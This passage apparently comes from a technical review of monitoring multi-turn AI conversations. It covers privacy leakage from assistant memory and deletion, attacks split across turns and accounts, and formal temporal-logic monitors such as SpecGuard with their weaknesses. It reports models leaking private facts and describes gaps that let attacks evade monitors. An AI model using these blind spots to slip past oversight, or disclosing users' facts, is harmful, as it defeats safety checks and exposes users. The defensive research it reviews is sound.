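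Breaking links also hinders ordinary tasks that need them. Supplying only one retrieved record eliminated disclosure for two memory systems, but the model then completed fewer tasks. A filter on the finished answers removed nearly all disclosures without reducing task completion, but it relied on information about what each task permitted, which a deployed system would have to obtain. The cases are artificial, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users face this risk.

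### Whether the information fits the setting

An inference can be accurate without being a privacy violation. A doctor who works out from three remarks that a patient is pregnant is doing her job, while an employer who works out the same about an employee is intruding. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the difference is whether the flow of information fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is passed on.

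When the woman gives her birth date to get a horoscope, the flow is appropriate. If the assistant later includes the date in a complaint to her landlord, that flow is probably inappropriate, even if the landlord learns nothing else. Contextual integrity therefore covers some harms that don't depend on accumulation. It must still be combined with the inference-based definition, because three flows that are each appropriate can together identify her.

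*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, who had an average of 147 stored facts each. Models wrote messages to recipients such as doctors, employers and loan officers. For each task, some facts were necessary to share and others were inappropriate. The researchers measured the share of facts that a model revealed in at least one task where they were inappropriate.

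With GPT-5, this share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the model answered each task five times, the share reached 25.1%, because different attempts leaked different facts. Some growth was inevitable, since a leaked fact stays in the count. The size of the increase still matters, because a test of one task would have made the model look almost perfectly safe. GPT-4o leaked 14.8% over five attempts, but it included only 44% of the necessary facts, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Telling models to be careful about privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

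The labels are a weakness of this test. GPT-5 produced them by judging each fact from the viewpoint of three types of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it, and the researchers kept only unanimous verdicts. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the dataset because many labels are missing and many memories make sense only alongside others. Some labels may be missing because the researchers left out disputed cases. This makes the remaining verdicts more credible but also removes the cases where people disagree about what is appropriate.

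*CI-Work*, which simulates office tasks, also found privacy violations, at rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. More useful assistants often violated privacy more. Training can also make a model more likely to share information where it doesn't belong. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that, after fine-tuning for helpfulness, bring up matters such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

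### What chat histories reveal

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, also tried to infer personality traits from real conversations, using the ChatGPT histories of 668 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a model trained on more than 62,000 chats identified traits such as agreeableness with up to 60% accuracy. How impressive this is depends on the number of categories, since guessing would be right half the time with two equally common categories and a third of the time with three.

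Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) were more sceptical in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* They tested three models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality from natural language. The two findings are compatible, because these models had no training for the task and an interview is much shorter than months of chats.

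Facts such as age, occupation and household size may be easier to infer than personality. Kaneko and colleagues built 300 simulated users from US census survey records and had each talk to an assistant for 80 sessions. After every session the assistant's model wrote a summary, and every fifth session it tried to infer 24 facts from all the summaries so far. The assistant could consult the summaries during conversations in only one of the study's two versions.

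By the end, the four models tested inferred between 56% and 65% of the facts correctly when the assistant had used its memory, and between 50% and 57% when it hadn't. These figures give less weight to facts that overlap, such as personal and household income. Some correct answers would be lucky guesses, because several facts have only two possible values. The small gap matters for designing safeguards, because it means that most of the exposure came from keeping a record at all. Preventing the assistant from consulting that record reduced the share of facts inferred correctly by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

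The extra leakage came from a loop between the assistant and the user. Suppose a user mentions changing shifts. The summary records it, and in a later session the assistant gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. More than a third of replies written with memory included information from an earlier session. When the researchers removed every mention of certain facts from the assistant's replies for ten sessions, users' later disclosures of those facts fell about twice as much as expected from the effect on the next message alone.

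Kaneko and colleagues found that instructing the assistant not to state or assume personal facts unless the user raised them reduced leakage to about the level seen without memory. The instruction preserved helpfulness and most of the improvement in continuity between sessions. This remedy is promising and easy to apply, though they tested it only with simulated users.

They also ran a pilot, without this remedy, in which eight real people discussed their own lives over 30 sessions. Participants were told not to state any of eight facts about themselves, such as age or occupation. The model still correctly inferred between three and six of these facts. For seven participants, it correctly inferred at least one fact that they didn't remember stating. Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the results show why asking users to watch what they say offers weak protection.

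### Stored memories and deletion

A user who wants to limit what others can infer needs to know what a system has stored and be able to delete it. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) tested whether users could do both on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They created two fictional people with 83 personal facts, including health conditions and family conflicts, and mentioned the facts in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember them.

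ChatGPT stored 81% of the facts and Claude 31%. On average, asking about particular facts recovered 21 percentage points more of them than the assistants' visible memory lists contained. Gemini and Copilot listed none of the facts. A user who relies on such a list to decide what to delete would therefore miss many facts that the assistant can still use.

Deletion was also incomplete. After the researchers had deleted all chats and memories, direct questions still recovered 26.7% of the facts from ChatGPT, 23.8% from Copilot and 13.4% from Replika, compared with 0.6% from Claude and none from Gemini. The researchers chose unusual values to make lucky guesses unlikely, although a fact such as sex is easy to guess. The ranking may not be stable, because in accounts that had received the facts in a different way, the figure was 1.9% for Copilot and 7.9% for Gemini.

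Stored facts can also reach other people. In a demonstration with Gemini, 59 of the 83 facts, including a home address and a miscarriage, appeared at least once in emails to an outside recipient. The demonstration shows that such leaks can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in normal use. Clearing the memory afterwards would not remove the facts from the recipient's inbox.

### Restricted information released in parts

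When a system releases restricted information in parts, the user is the observer. Glukhov and colleagues argue that checking whether each answer is acceptable cannot prevent this, because someone can combine acceptable answers into knowledge the system would have refused to provide directly. In their experiments, answers from a model protected by a guard model raised a weaker model's confidence in the correct answers to restricted multiple-choice questions. This result supports their argument, although choosing the right option is much easier than causing harm with the knowledge.

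The proposed guarantee keeps the expected leakage over a series of k questions below a chosen limit, for the worst possible set of questions and for every observer in a specified group. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers are suitably independent, k answers leak at most k × ε. Otherwise the bound needs an additional term for what the answers reveal about one another. This resembles the composition rule in differential privacy, but it limits knowledge of a forbidden answer instead of information about a person.

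A system can meet the limit by randomly replacing some answers with an empty reply. If the worst possible answer would leak L, the system gives its real answer with probability ε/L, or always if ε is larger than L. Suppose L is 2 and the operator allows a total leakage of 1 over 20 questions. Each question has an allowance of 0.05, so the system can give a real answer only 2.5% of the time. Its usefulness falls to 2.5% of what it was, for both honest and malicious users.

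Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every mechanism with such a guarantee has a safety-utility trade-off. The more closely an honest user's question matches the restricted one, the less the system can teach her beyond the permitted leakage. A chemistry student might therefore lose a lot of useful information, while a user asking about poetry need not lose any if the operator can apply the mechanism only to relevant questions.

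The guarantee is hard to apply because an operator would have to know what observers already believe and find the most revealing set of questions, and neither is feasible for unrestricted text. The total also depends on k, which has no clear limit if a person can open new accounts. The definition is still useful because it identifies the right quantity to estimate. Some monitors try to estimate it by keeping a running score of accumulated information.

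### Misuse spread over several conversations

Combining one user's sessions doesn't help when someone divides a harmful project among several accounts. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers split a hacking operation against about thirty targets into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that does this while the conversations are in progress. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough evidence, a language model examines the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

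The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that examined each conversation separately caught 75% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the one that examined conversations separately caught 55%, and each wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

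This is a moderate improvement. The ordinary monitor's 55% shows that many of these attacks included at least one conversation that looked suspicious on its own, so the test isn't limited to harm that is visible only in combination. False alarms would also be a serious problem at scale. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in about 14,700 of them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

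Monitoring across accounts also conflicts with protecting users from cumulative disclosure. To find related requests, an operator has to keep conversations and compare them, and the same records could help someone identify the woman with the horoscope. Deleting the records after a day would protect her better, but the monitor would miss any project spread over a week.

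## Stating the properties formally and checking them by rule

In the monitor that Brown and colleagues tested, a language model makes the final decision. With a formal rule, the operator instead states in advance exactly which transcripts break the rule, and a program applies it the same way every time. This is easy for a daily limit on deposits but much harder for flattery, reliance or a gradual loss of privacy, because somebody first has to define them in terms of facts that a program can check.

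### Safety, liveness and monitorability

In formal methods, a "safety property" need not involve danger. The computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider wrote the standard definitions of the term and its counterpart, "liveness property", in the 1980s. The definitions allow a trace to go on forever, which suits a chatbot account that someone may use for years.

If a transcript violates a safety property, some finite prefix of it already shows the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. An example is "The assistant never moves a user's savings before explaining the terms." An assistant that moves the money first has violated this property, even if it explains the terms afterward.

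A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as "the assistant mentions a crisis line at some point". If the assistant hasn't mentioned one by turn 50, it could still do so in turn 51, so no prefix of a conversation permanently violates the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "no transfer until the assistant has explained the terms", read strictly, combines the safety property that no transfer happens before the explanation with the liveness property that the explanation eventually happens.

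A monitor can check only a prefix, the part of the conversation that has happened so far. Researchers call a property monitorable if, after every prefix, some continuation would allow a final verdict. The crisis-line property is monitorable because one mention confirms it, although no prefix can refute it. "Every sign of distress eventually leads to a mention of the crisis line" is not monitorable. After any prefix, the user might show distress again and the assistant might still mention the crisis line later, so neither verdict is ever final.

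Adding a deadline solves the problem. "The assistant mentions the crisis line within two turns of every sign of distress" is a safety property, because once two turns pass without a mention, nothing later in the conversation can undo the violation. The operator has to choose the number of turns, and with a limit of two, a good reply that first mentions the line in the third turn counts as a failure.

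When an AI agent carries out tasks with software tools, a checker can sometimes test a liveness property before the agent acts. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) had an agent write its whole plan as a short program, then checked the plan with a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through a system. The model checker could reject a plan that opened a security ticket but never resolved or escalated it. A conversation has no such plan because the user writes half of it as it goes along.

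### Temporal logic on finite transcripts

A formal rule is built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one turn, such as "the user mentions a nut allergy". Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these facts using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time.

| Operator | Symbol | When it is true at turn t |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | X p | p is true at turn t + 1 |
| Eventually p | F p | p is true at turn t or some later turn |
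| Previously p | Y p | p was true at turn t − 1 |
| Once p | O p | p is true at turn t or was true at some earlier turn |
| Historically p | H p | p is true at turn t and was true at every earlier turn |
| p since q | p S q | q was true at some turn up to t, and p has been true at every turn after it |

On a finite transcript, a "next" statement is false at the last turn because no turn follows it, and "eventually" covers only the turns that exist. "The assistant eventually mentions a crisis line" can therefore be false when checked after turn 3 of a conversation and true when checked after turn 5.

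The earlier example of the nut and shellfish allergies shows what this language adds to a running score. No total of scores could separate the safe pair of conversations from the dangerous pair, but a temporal rule can do it easily:

H(suggests nuts → not O(mentions nut allergy))

A second rule covers shellfish in the same way. Together, the two rules give the right verdict on all four conversations, however many turns separate the mention of the allergy from the recipe.

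"Since", written S, is useful for conditions that begin and end. Suppose a user mentions wanting to hurt herself. The formula "(not says she is safe) S (mentions self-harm)" stays true until she says that she is safe, and an operator could require extra caution for as long as it holds. "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and the whole formula was true one turn ago. A monitor can therefore evaluate it without rereading the conversation, by storing one yes-or-no value from the previous turn.

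*ppLTLTT* (Azzopardi and others, 2023), which describes a tool for translating past-time rules, notes that past operators don't let LTL express anything new but make rules shorter and more intuitive.

Even a short requirement can translate into several different formulas. "A crisis line follows every sign of distress" might mean that the line appears in the same reply, the next one, or any later one, and only the person who wrote the requirement can say which is right.

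### Comparing a conversation with a fresh one

Some requirements can't be checked from a single transcript, however expressive the logic. For example, drift can be measured against the reply the model would give in a fresh conversation. Suppose one assistant endorses every theory from the first turn, and another does so only after a long chat. Both could produce the same forty-turn transcript, but only the first would be behaving as it would in a fresh conversation, so no list of acceptable transcripts can separate them. "The model behaves as it would in a fresh conversation" is therefore a hyperproperty, a requirement that relates several traces to one another.

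A monitor that follows one conversation has no second conversation to compare it with, but it may be able to create one. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, distinguish traces that a monitor observes from traces that it constructs while running, using functions called generators. To check for drift, a generator could send the user's latest message to a new copy of the model. To check the assistant that advises women to ask for lower salaries, it could replay a woman's messages with the details changed to a man's.

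Chalupa and colleagues developed the method for ordinary software, and a language model's randomness makes it harder to apply. If the rule requires the late reply to match every fresh reply, ordinary variation between replies will soon break it. If the rule requires only that some possible fresh reply matches, twenty mismatches don't show that it was broken, because the twenty-first might match. A useful version has to compare how often each kind of reply occurs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, identifies the same limitation in temporal logic generally. Standard rules either hold or fail, so statistical methods are needed to assess how likely a random system is to be safe.

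### How SpecGuard checks a conversation

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal rules to jailbreaks spread over several turns. Its monitor reads only the transcript and uses no neural network.

It uses 15 atomic propositions. Six describe the user's message, such as whether it pursues a harmful objective, asks for steps or asks the assistant to continue. Seven describe the reply, such as whether it has substantive content, gives procedural detail or is an effective refusal. The other two summarise the history, including whether an earlier turn established the objective that the user now refers to.

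Li, Chen and colleagues left verdicts such as "harmful delivery" out of the 15 propositions, because a rule that only repeated another classifier's conclusion would add nothing.

The program finds the facts by running 52 text matchers, in English and Chinese, based on word lists, patterns and structures such as numbered steps. Six more matchers connect pieces of evidence, for example by linking "continue" to an earlier request in the same risk category. The program also records the words that triggered each fact.

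Ten rules describe forbidden patterns. Four look for a pattern within one turn and six look across two consecutive turns. All ten require evidence that the assistant helped, so a harmful request alone never raises an alarm. The continuation rule is

F(harmful objective and X(continuation request and substantive help)).

"Substantive help" means a reply that has substantive content, contains at least one kind of concrete detail and is not an effective refusal. The formula is true if the user pursues a harmful objective in some turn and, in the next turn, asks the assistant to continue and gets substantive help.

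The program turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as each turn arrives. The automaton for the continuation rule needs three states. It starts in "searching", moves to "waiting" after a turn with a harmful objective, and moves from there to "violation" if the next turn completes the pattern. Otherwise, it stays in "waiting" if that next turn also contains a harmful objective and returns to "searching" if it doesn't.

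To see this at work, suppose that the forbidden objective is opening someone else's locked biscuit tin.

| Turn | What happens | Facts that matter to the rule | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks how long biscuits keep, and the assistant answers | None | Searching |
| 2 | She says she wants to get into her brother's tin, and the assistant refuses | Harmful objective | Waiting |
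| 3 | She asks about the weather, and the assistant answers | None | Searching |
| 4 | She brings up the tin again, and the assistant says that some locks are simple | Harmful objective | Waiting |
| 5 | She writes "go on", and the assistant explains how to open the lock | Continuation request, substantive help | Violation |

The violation state is permanent because no later turn can undo a completed pattern. "None of the ten patterns ever occurs" is therefore a safety property.

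An alarm comes with a record that Li, Chen and colleagues call a witness. In this example, it would list the continuation rule, turns 4 and 5, the facts found in each turn, and the words those facts were based on. It would also contain digital fingerprints of the rule and the sequence of facts, so that a second program could replay the decision and detect any change. In a test on 5,000 random sequences of facts, 995 raised alarms, and all 1,652 witnesses replayed correctly.

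An operator can run the monitor on stored transcripts or live conversations. In a live conversation, the system releases each reply only after all ten automata have processed it and none has reached its violation state. The whole procedure took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary Apple processor. Unlike a guard model that rereads the whole conversation after every turn, the automata process each turn once, because their states store all the information from earlier turns needed to check the rules.

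### What the SpecGuard results show

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,075 conversations from three benchmarks. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged conversations that are harmful). They also ran the four same-turn rules alone on the same facts.

| Benchmark | Best guard model (F1) | Same-turn rules only (F1) | All ten rules (F1) | Extra harmful conversations flagged | Extra false alarms |
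|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 25 of 1,981 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 172 of 2,005 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 | 184 of 1,680 | 5 |

The cross-turn rules help on the two English benchmarks, where they catch another 9% and 11% of the harmful conversations while adding very few false alarms. They add little on the Chinese benchmark. Most attacks that the monitor catches contain at least one turn that breaks a same-turn rule.

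However, this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of memory, because one of the four same-turn rules uses the proposition "the active context concerns a harmful objective", which already summarises earlier turns. The experiment measures the benefit of the "next" operator, and the benefit of using the history at all could be larger.

The lead over the four guard models is harder to interpret because SpecGuard had access to the conversation history, while the guard models judged each turn alone. A conversation counted as flagged if they flagged any turn. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of formal rules from the effect of more context. SafeDream is a learned detector that accumulates evidence across turns, and its own paper reports F1 scores of about 0.90 on both SafeDialBench and SafeMTData. The test procedures differed, so that comparison is also imperfect, but it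 suggests that much of the gap comes from context.

Some of the guard models' figures also conflict. On SafeMTData, GuardReasoner-8B caught 58.3% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 6.5%. If its verdicts came from a score, that score would rank a random attack above a random harmless conversation at least 54% of the time. The reported figure is 34.2%, so the ranking must not have used the same score as the verdicts.

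Another problem with SafeMTData is that it labels every complete attack as positive, even if the assistant refused at the end. SpecGuard's rules flag a conversation only if there is evidence that the assistant helped. If the assistant gave no help in any turn, SpecGuard is correct not to flag the conversation, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a monitor recognises attempted attacks rather than successful ones.

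None of the benchmarks resembles months of ordinary use. The conversations average about five turns, and more than half contain an attack. On the English SafeDialBench, the monitor flagged 10.7% of harmless conversations. At that rate, if one real conversation in 1,000 contained such an attack, fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

The rules also cover only short stretches of a conversation. If the user in the example had asked about the weather between turns 4 and 5, the continuation rule would have missed the pattern. SpecGuard has another rule for this case, which uses the proposition that an earlier turn established the objective. But the text-matching program decides how long an objective stays active and passes only the result to the logic. For harms that build up over fifty turns, most of the checking would happen when the program computes these history propositions.

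Results for agents are less encouraging. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied general temporal rules to recorded attacks from existing benchmarks and found that checking for risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. Most of the records lacked the approvals, timestamps and changes of state that the rules were designed to check. Temporal rules may be more useful than such tests suggest, but showing this will require benchmarks in which the verdict depends on the order of events.

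### TemporalGuard and rules about the past

Li, Chen and colleagues write that no earlier work had applied runtime verification (checking a system against a formal rule as it runs) to a language model's conversational behaviour. TemporalGuard, another system from 2026, also does this. Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled presented it at a symposium on AI verification in Lisbon in July 2026. Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as using past-time temporal logic to enforce constraints on the conversation so far.

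The two systems look in opposite directions, but this makes little difference to what they can express. SpecGuard's continuation rule looks forward from the harmful objective. An equivalent rule looks back from the help:

O(continuation request and substantive help and Y(harmful objective)).

Artale, Geatti and colleagues, in *An optimal pastification algorithm for 𝖫𝖳𝖫[𝖷, 𝖥] and 𝖫𝖳𝖫[𝖷,𝖦]*, give a general method for this kind of translation. It covers rules built from "next" and "eventually", the same fragment of the logic that SpecGuard uses. The running time can grow exponentially with the length of the rule, which hardly matters for rules as short as SpecGuard's. Past-time rules suit live monitoring because a monitor has access only to the conversation so far.

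A bigger practical difference is where the rules come from. SpecGuard's designers used safety policies, studies of jailbreaks and sample conversations to write a fixed set of rules for one kind of attack. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, TemporalGuard also deals with extracting temporal formulas from language. Two of its designers, Cohen and Peled, had worked on this before in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (2024). They had a language model translate written requirements into past-time formulas and then write the monitoring program, checking its own output along the way.

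Models vary in how well they write such rules. When Nikolaou and colleagues asked four models for formulas directly, only 182 of GPT-4.1 nano's 655 were usable, mostly because it invented names for facts that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 554, of which 551 were usable. A usable formula can still express the wrong requirement, so someone has to read it. SpecGuard's designers also had to check that their rules expressed the right requirement, since no law or manual defines a multi-turn jailbreak precisely enough to copy.

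### Rates and running totals

Plain past-time logic can count to a fixed number. If p means "the user makes a deposit", then O(p and Y O(p and Y O p)) is true once there have been three deposits. That is enough to track the total if every deposit is £40, but the logic cannot add up deposits of arbitrary size.

LTL also can't compare two counts that may grow without limit. Suppose a rule should raise an alarm whenever flattering replies outnumber critical ones, and an automaton with 100 states is used to check it. There are 101 possible counts from 0 to 100 flattering replies, so at least two of them must lead to the same state. Say these are 40 and 70. If 50 critical replies follow, the alarm should sound in the second case but not in the first. But the automaton was in the same state before those 50 replies, so it must give the same verdict in both cases. The argument works for any fixed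 number of states, and every LTL rule on finite transcripts corresponds to an automaton with a fixed number.

Rates over a window of recent turns are also a problem. If the window is a fixed number of turns, a rule could in principle list every pattern that reaches the limit. But for "at least 60 flattering replies in the last 100", nobody could write the list, because there are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 60 replies out of 100.

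Richer languages remove some of these limits. First-order temporal logic adds variables, so one rule can cover every allergy: for any ingredient x, the assistant never suggests x after the user has mentioned an allergy to x. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) derives a language for agents from this logic. Conversation monitoring appears to be moving toward richer languages too. The programme of RV 2026, a runtime verification conference, includes DejaVuGuard, a new system by the researchers who built TemporalGuard, and a paper on monitoring conversations with first-order temporal logic.

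Variables alone don't let a formula add up numbers. *Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language* presents PyDejaVu, which lets an operator write part of a property as ordinary program code and part as a formula. The code could keep the betting total and pass the logic a single fact, "the total is above £100". The operator can then monitor almost anything a program can calculate, but a proof about the formula doesn't cover mistakes in the code.

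### A rule for each of the three harms

For drift, take the first running example, in which the assistant inflates a user's theory about gravity. One possible rule is that the assistant must not call the theory a discovery unless the user has reported an independent check:

H(calls it a discovery → O(reports independent check)).

This rule would catch a fortieth reply that calls the theory a breakthrough, but not an assistant that moves from "promising" to "remarkable" and stops just short of "discovery". A better proposition might be "the reply endorses the theory 30 points more strongly than the first reply did", but a judge would then have to measure the endorsement, which is the difficult part, and the formula would only check that the proposition is never true. The user can also satisfy the rule by saying that a friend who knows physics was impressed. And because the rule covers only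 the assistant's words, a chatbot can mislead the user without breaking it by reporting only the true facts that suit him.

For dependence, the rule could apply to the user who asks what to do before every decision. Let d mean that the assistant makes a decision for her without asking what she thinks, and let a mean that it asks. The rule could forbid

d and Y(not a S (d and Y(not a S d))).

In words, the assistant must not make three decisions for her without asking for her view in between. The rule is easy to check once the facts are known, and it resembles the mild step that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. But the assistant would break it by choosing a recipe, a train and a birthday card for a busy person who isn't dependent on it. It could also follow the rule with a dependent user by asking for her view after every second decision, even if she always answers "you choose".

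A better formula would not solve this, because whether her reliance leaves her worse off depends on how her life with the chatbot compares with her life without it. This resembles a hyperproperty, but the histories to compare are not transcripts. A generator can produce a missing transcript by running a fresh copy of the model, but it can't produce a record of how the same user would have lived for six months without a chatbot.

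Disclosure comes closest to success. For the user who reveals her identity in pieces, the rule is

H not(O(birth date) and O(sex) and O(occupation)).

This is a safety property, and a monitor for it needs only three yes-or-no values. It doesn't have to store the birth date, so it creates much less of a privacy risk than a monitor that keeps whole conversations. It must, however, carry the three values from one session to the next. It could also warn her after the second fact, because an alarm after the third comes too late.

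It is hard to know which combinations of facts to forbid. The 24 kinds of fact that Kaneko and colleagues studied can form 2,024 sets of three, and whether a set identifies someone also depends on the values. In the earlier example of a city of a million people, the three facts nearly always singled the user out, but if one person in ten had her occupation, about two other women would also fit. First-order logic can refer to the occupation, but the monitor would still need population data to know how rare it is. It would also need to recognise that "I start at six tomorrow" is information about her job.

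### From language to symbols

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that each of SpecGuard's automata reaches its violation state exactly when the corresponding formula is true. The proof takes the sequence of facts as given and, as they acknowledge, does not establish whether those facts match the conversation. Computer scientists call this missing step grounding.

Grounding is easiest when the events are already symbols, as tool calls are. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify a customer before it looks up an order. In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera, and an agent protected by a guard model instead of Agent-C looked up the order and revealed its details without first checking who she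 was.

Agent-C checks each call while the model is still generating it. It converts the rule and the calls so far into a logical formula and uses a solver to test whether the new call would break the rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Perfect compliance is expected, because the system blocks every call that breaks the rules. The task completion result is more informative, because it shows that blocking those calls didn't make the agent less useful.

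A program can check with certainty whether an agent looked up an order, because a tool call has a name and arguments. Judging whether a reply is flattering is less certain. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) argues that matching text is fragile because a model can express the same thing in many ways, so its method monitors sequences of actions instead. This method can't be used when the conversation itself causes the harm.

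Instead of word lists like SpecGuard's, the TRAC system in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label the facts and logic to reason about time. The researchers also tested language models on both jobs at once, but left TRAC out of this experiment because, "assuming the labels are correct, it makes no mistakes". The language models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart, as the number of rules grew and as each step contained more facts. This drop in accuracy is a good reason to use logic to check the order of events, though the result still depends on correct labels.

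Small labelling errors add up. Over 50 turns, 15 propositions require 750 labels, and if 99% are right, seven or eight are wrong. The continuation rule depends on five judgements: whether one turn contains the objective, and whether the next contains a request to continue, substantive content, concrete detail and no refusal. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. Overlapping rules can catch some of the missed cases, but each extra rule can also raise false alarms.

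For some harms, a reliable label may not exist yet. None of the set-ups that Nguyen and colleagues tested could detect compulsive return or a user's claim that she no longer needs other people. A dependence rule that used either proposition would never raise a correct alarm, even if its automaton were perfect.

SpecGuard's witnesses help with only one kind of grounding error, false alarms. If a matcher flags a novelist's question as a real plan, the witness shows a reviewer the words that triggered the alarm, and she can dismiss it. But a matcher can also miss a harmful request because the user phrased it in an unusual way, in which case there is no alarm and no witness to review.

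## Monitors that score the conversation so far

A rule like SpecGuard's gives a yes or a no. A monitor can instead keep a score that rises with the evidence, which suits harms where no single turn breaks a rule. Such a monitor has a state, a rule for updating the state after each turn, and a rule for acting on it. The state may be one number, a list of facts or the internal values of a neural network.

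### A running score that fades

The simplest version is

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + xₜ,

where xₜ is the score of the newest turn and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old score that the monitor keeps. The monitor raises an alarm when sₜ reaches a limit. If λ is 1, the score is a plain total. If λ is 0, the monitor is just a per-turn classifier.

Suppose the third user gives her birth date in turn 1, her sex in turn 3 and her occupation in turn 6 of one conversation. Each fact adds one point to the score, and the alarm threshold is 2.

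| Turn | New points | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.9 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 (alarm) | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.32 (alarm) | 1.16 |

The plain total raises the alarm after the second fact, in time to warn her. With λ = 0.9 the alarm comes after the third fact, which is too late, and with λ = 0.5 it never comes.

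Even λ = 0.9 fails if the user reveals facts slowly enough. With one fact every six turns, the score reaches 2 at the fifth fact, but with one every seven turns it never rises above 1.92. In general, if a user adds one point every k turns, the score never exceeds 1/(1 − λᵏ).

Decay is a poor choice for disclosure, because a birth date doesn't become less revealing with age. But without decay, errors accumulate in the score. If one harmless turn in 50 is wrongly given a point, the plain total reaches 2 after 100 turns on average, while a score with λ = 0.9 reaches 2 only after at least three such errors close together. Decay therefore suits signals that go stale, such as a flash of anger, and a monitor can use a different rate for each kind of signal.

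### Drift, disclosure and fading refusals in one score

The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, which Mishra and colleagues published in July 2026, tracks three signals. Semantic drift is the distance between a vector for the user's opening aim and a vector for a current summary of the conversation. The information-accumulation graph records the people, organisations and places in the assistant's replies and what the replies disclose about each. The compliance gradient is the trend in refusals over the last six turns and rises when the assistant refuses less often.

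In their example, the graph has six slots for a person: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. The framework's score is the share of the profile that is known, weighted by sensitivity, times the square of the share of slots filled. With equal weights, three filled slots give 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and six give 1. The formula reflects how the last few facts can matter most. It would still miss the third user, partly because three facts can identify her while much of the profile is empty, and partly because the graph is built only from the assistant's replies, so it omits any fact she states that the assistant never repeats.

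For long sessions, Mishra and colleagues recommend letting old attributes fade to keep the graph small. They acknowledge that a short memory can miss someone who appears in turn 5 and again in turn 45.

The framework was tested on 1,200 artificial eight-turn conversations. In the harmful half, the user split a forbidden request into fragments, wore down the assistant's refusals or collected facts about a person. The other half were harmless and covered matching topics. A weighted sum of the three signals was barely better than chance at telling the two halves apart. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

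CRA-Net is a small neural network that reads the three signals and five other features after each turn and keeps a state of 128 numbers. At first it did much better, flagging only 0.8% of harmless conversations at the same target recall. But when GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates behind the conversations, and the researchers trained and tested the network again, the rate rose to 42.5%, because much of the first result had come from recognising stock phrases. A variant called CRA-Net DA, whose training discourages it from relying on features specific to one kind of attack, flagged 17.5% of harmless conversations in the reworded set.

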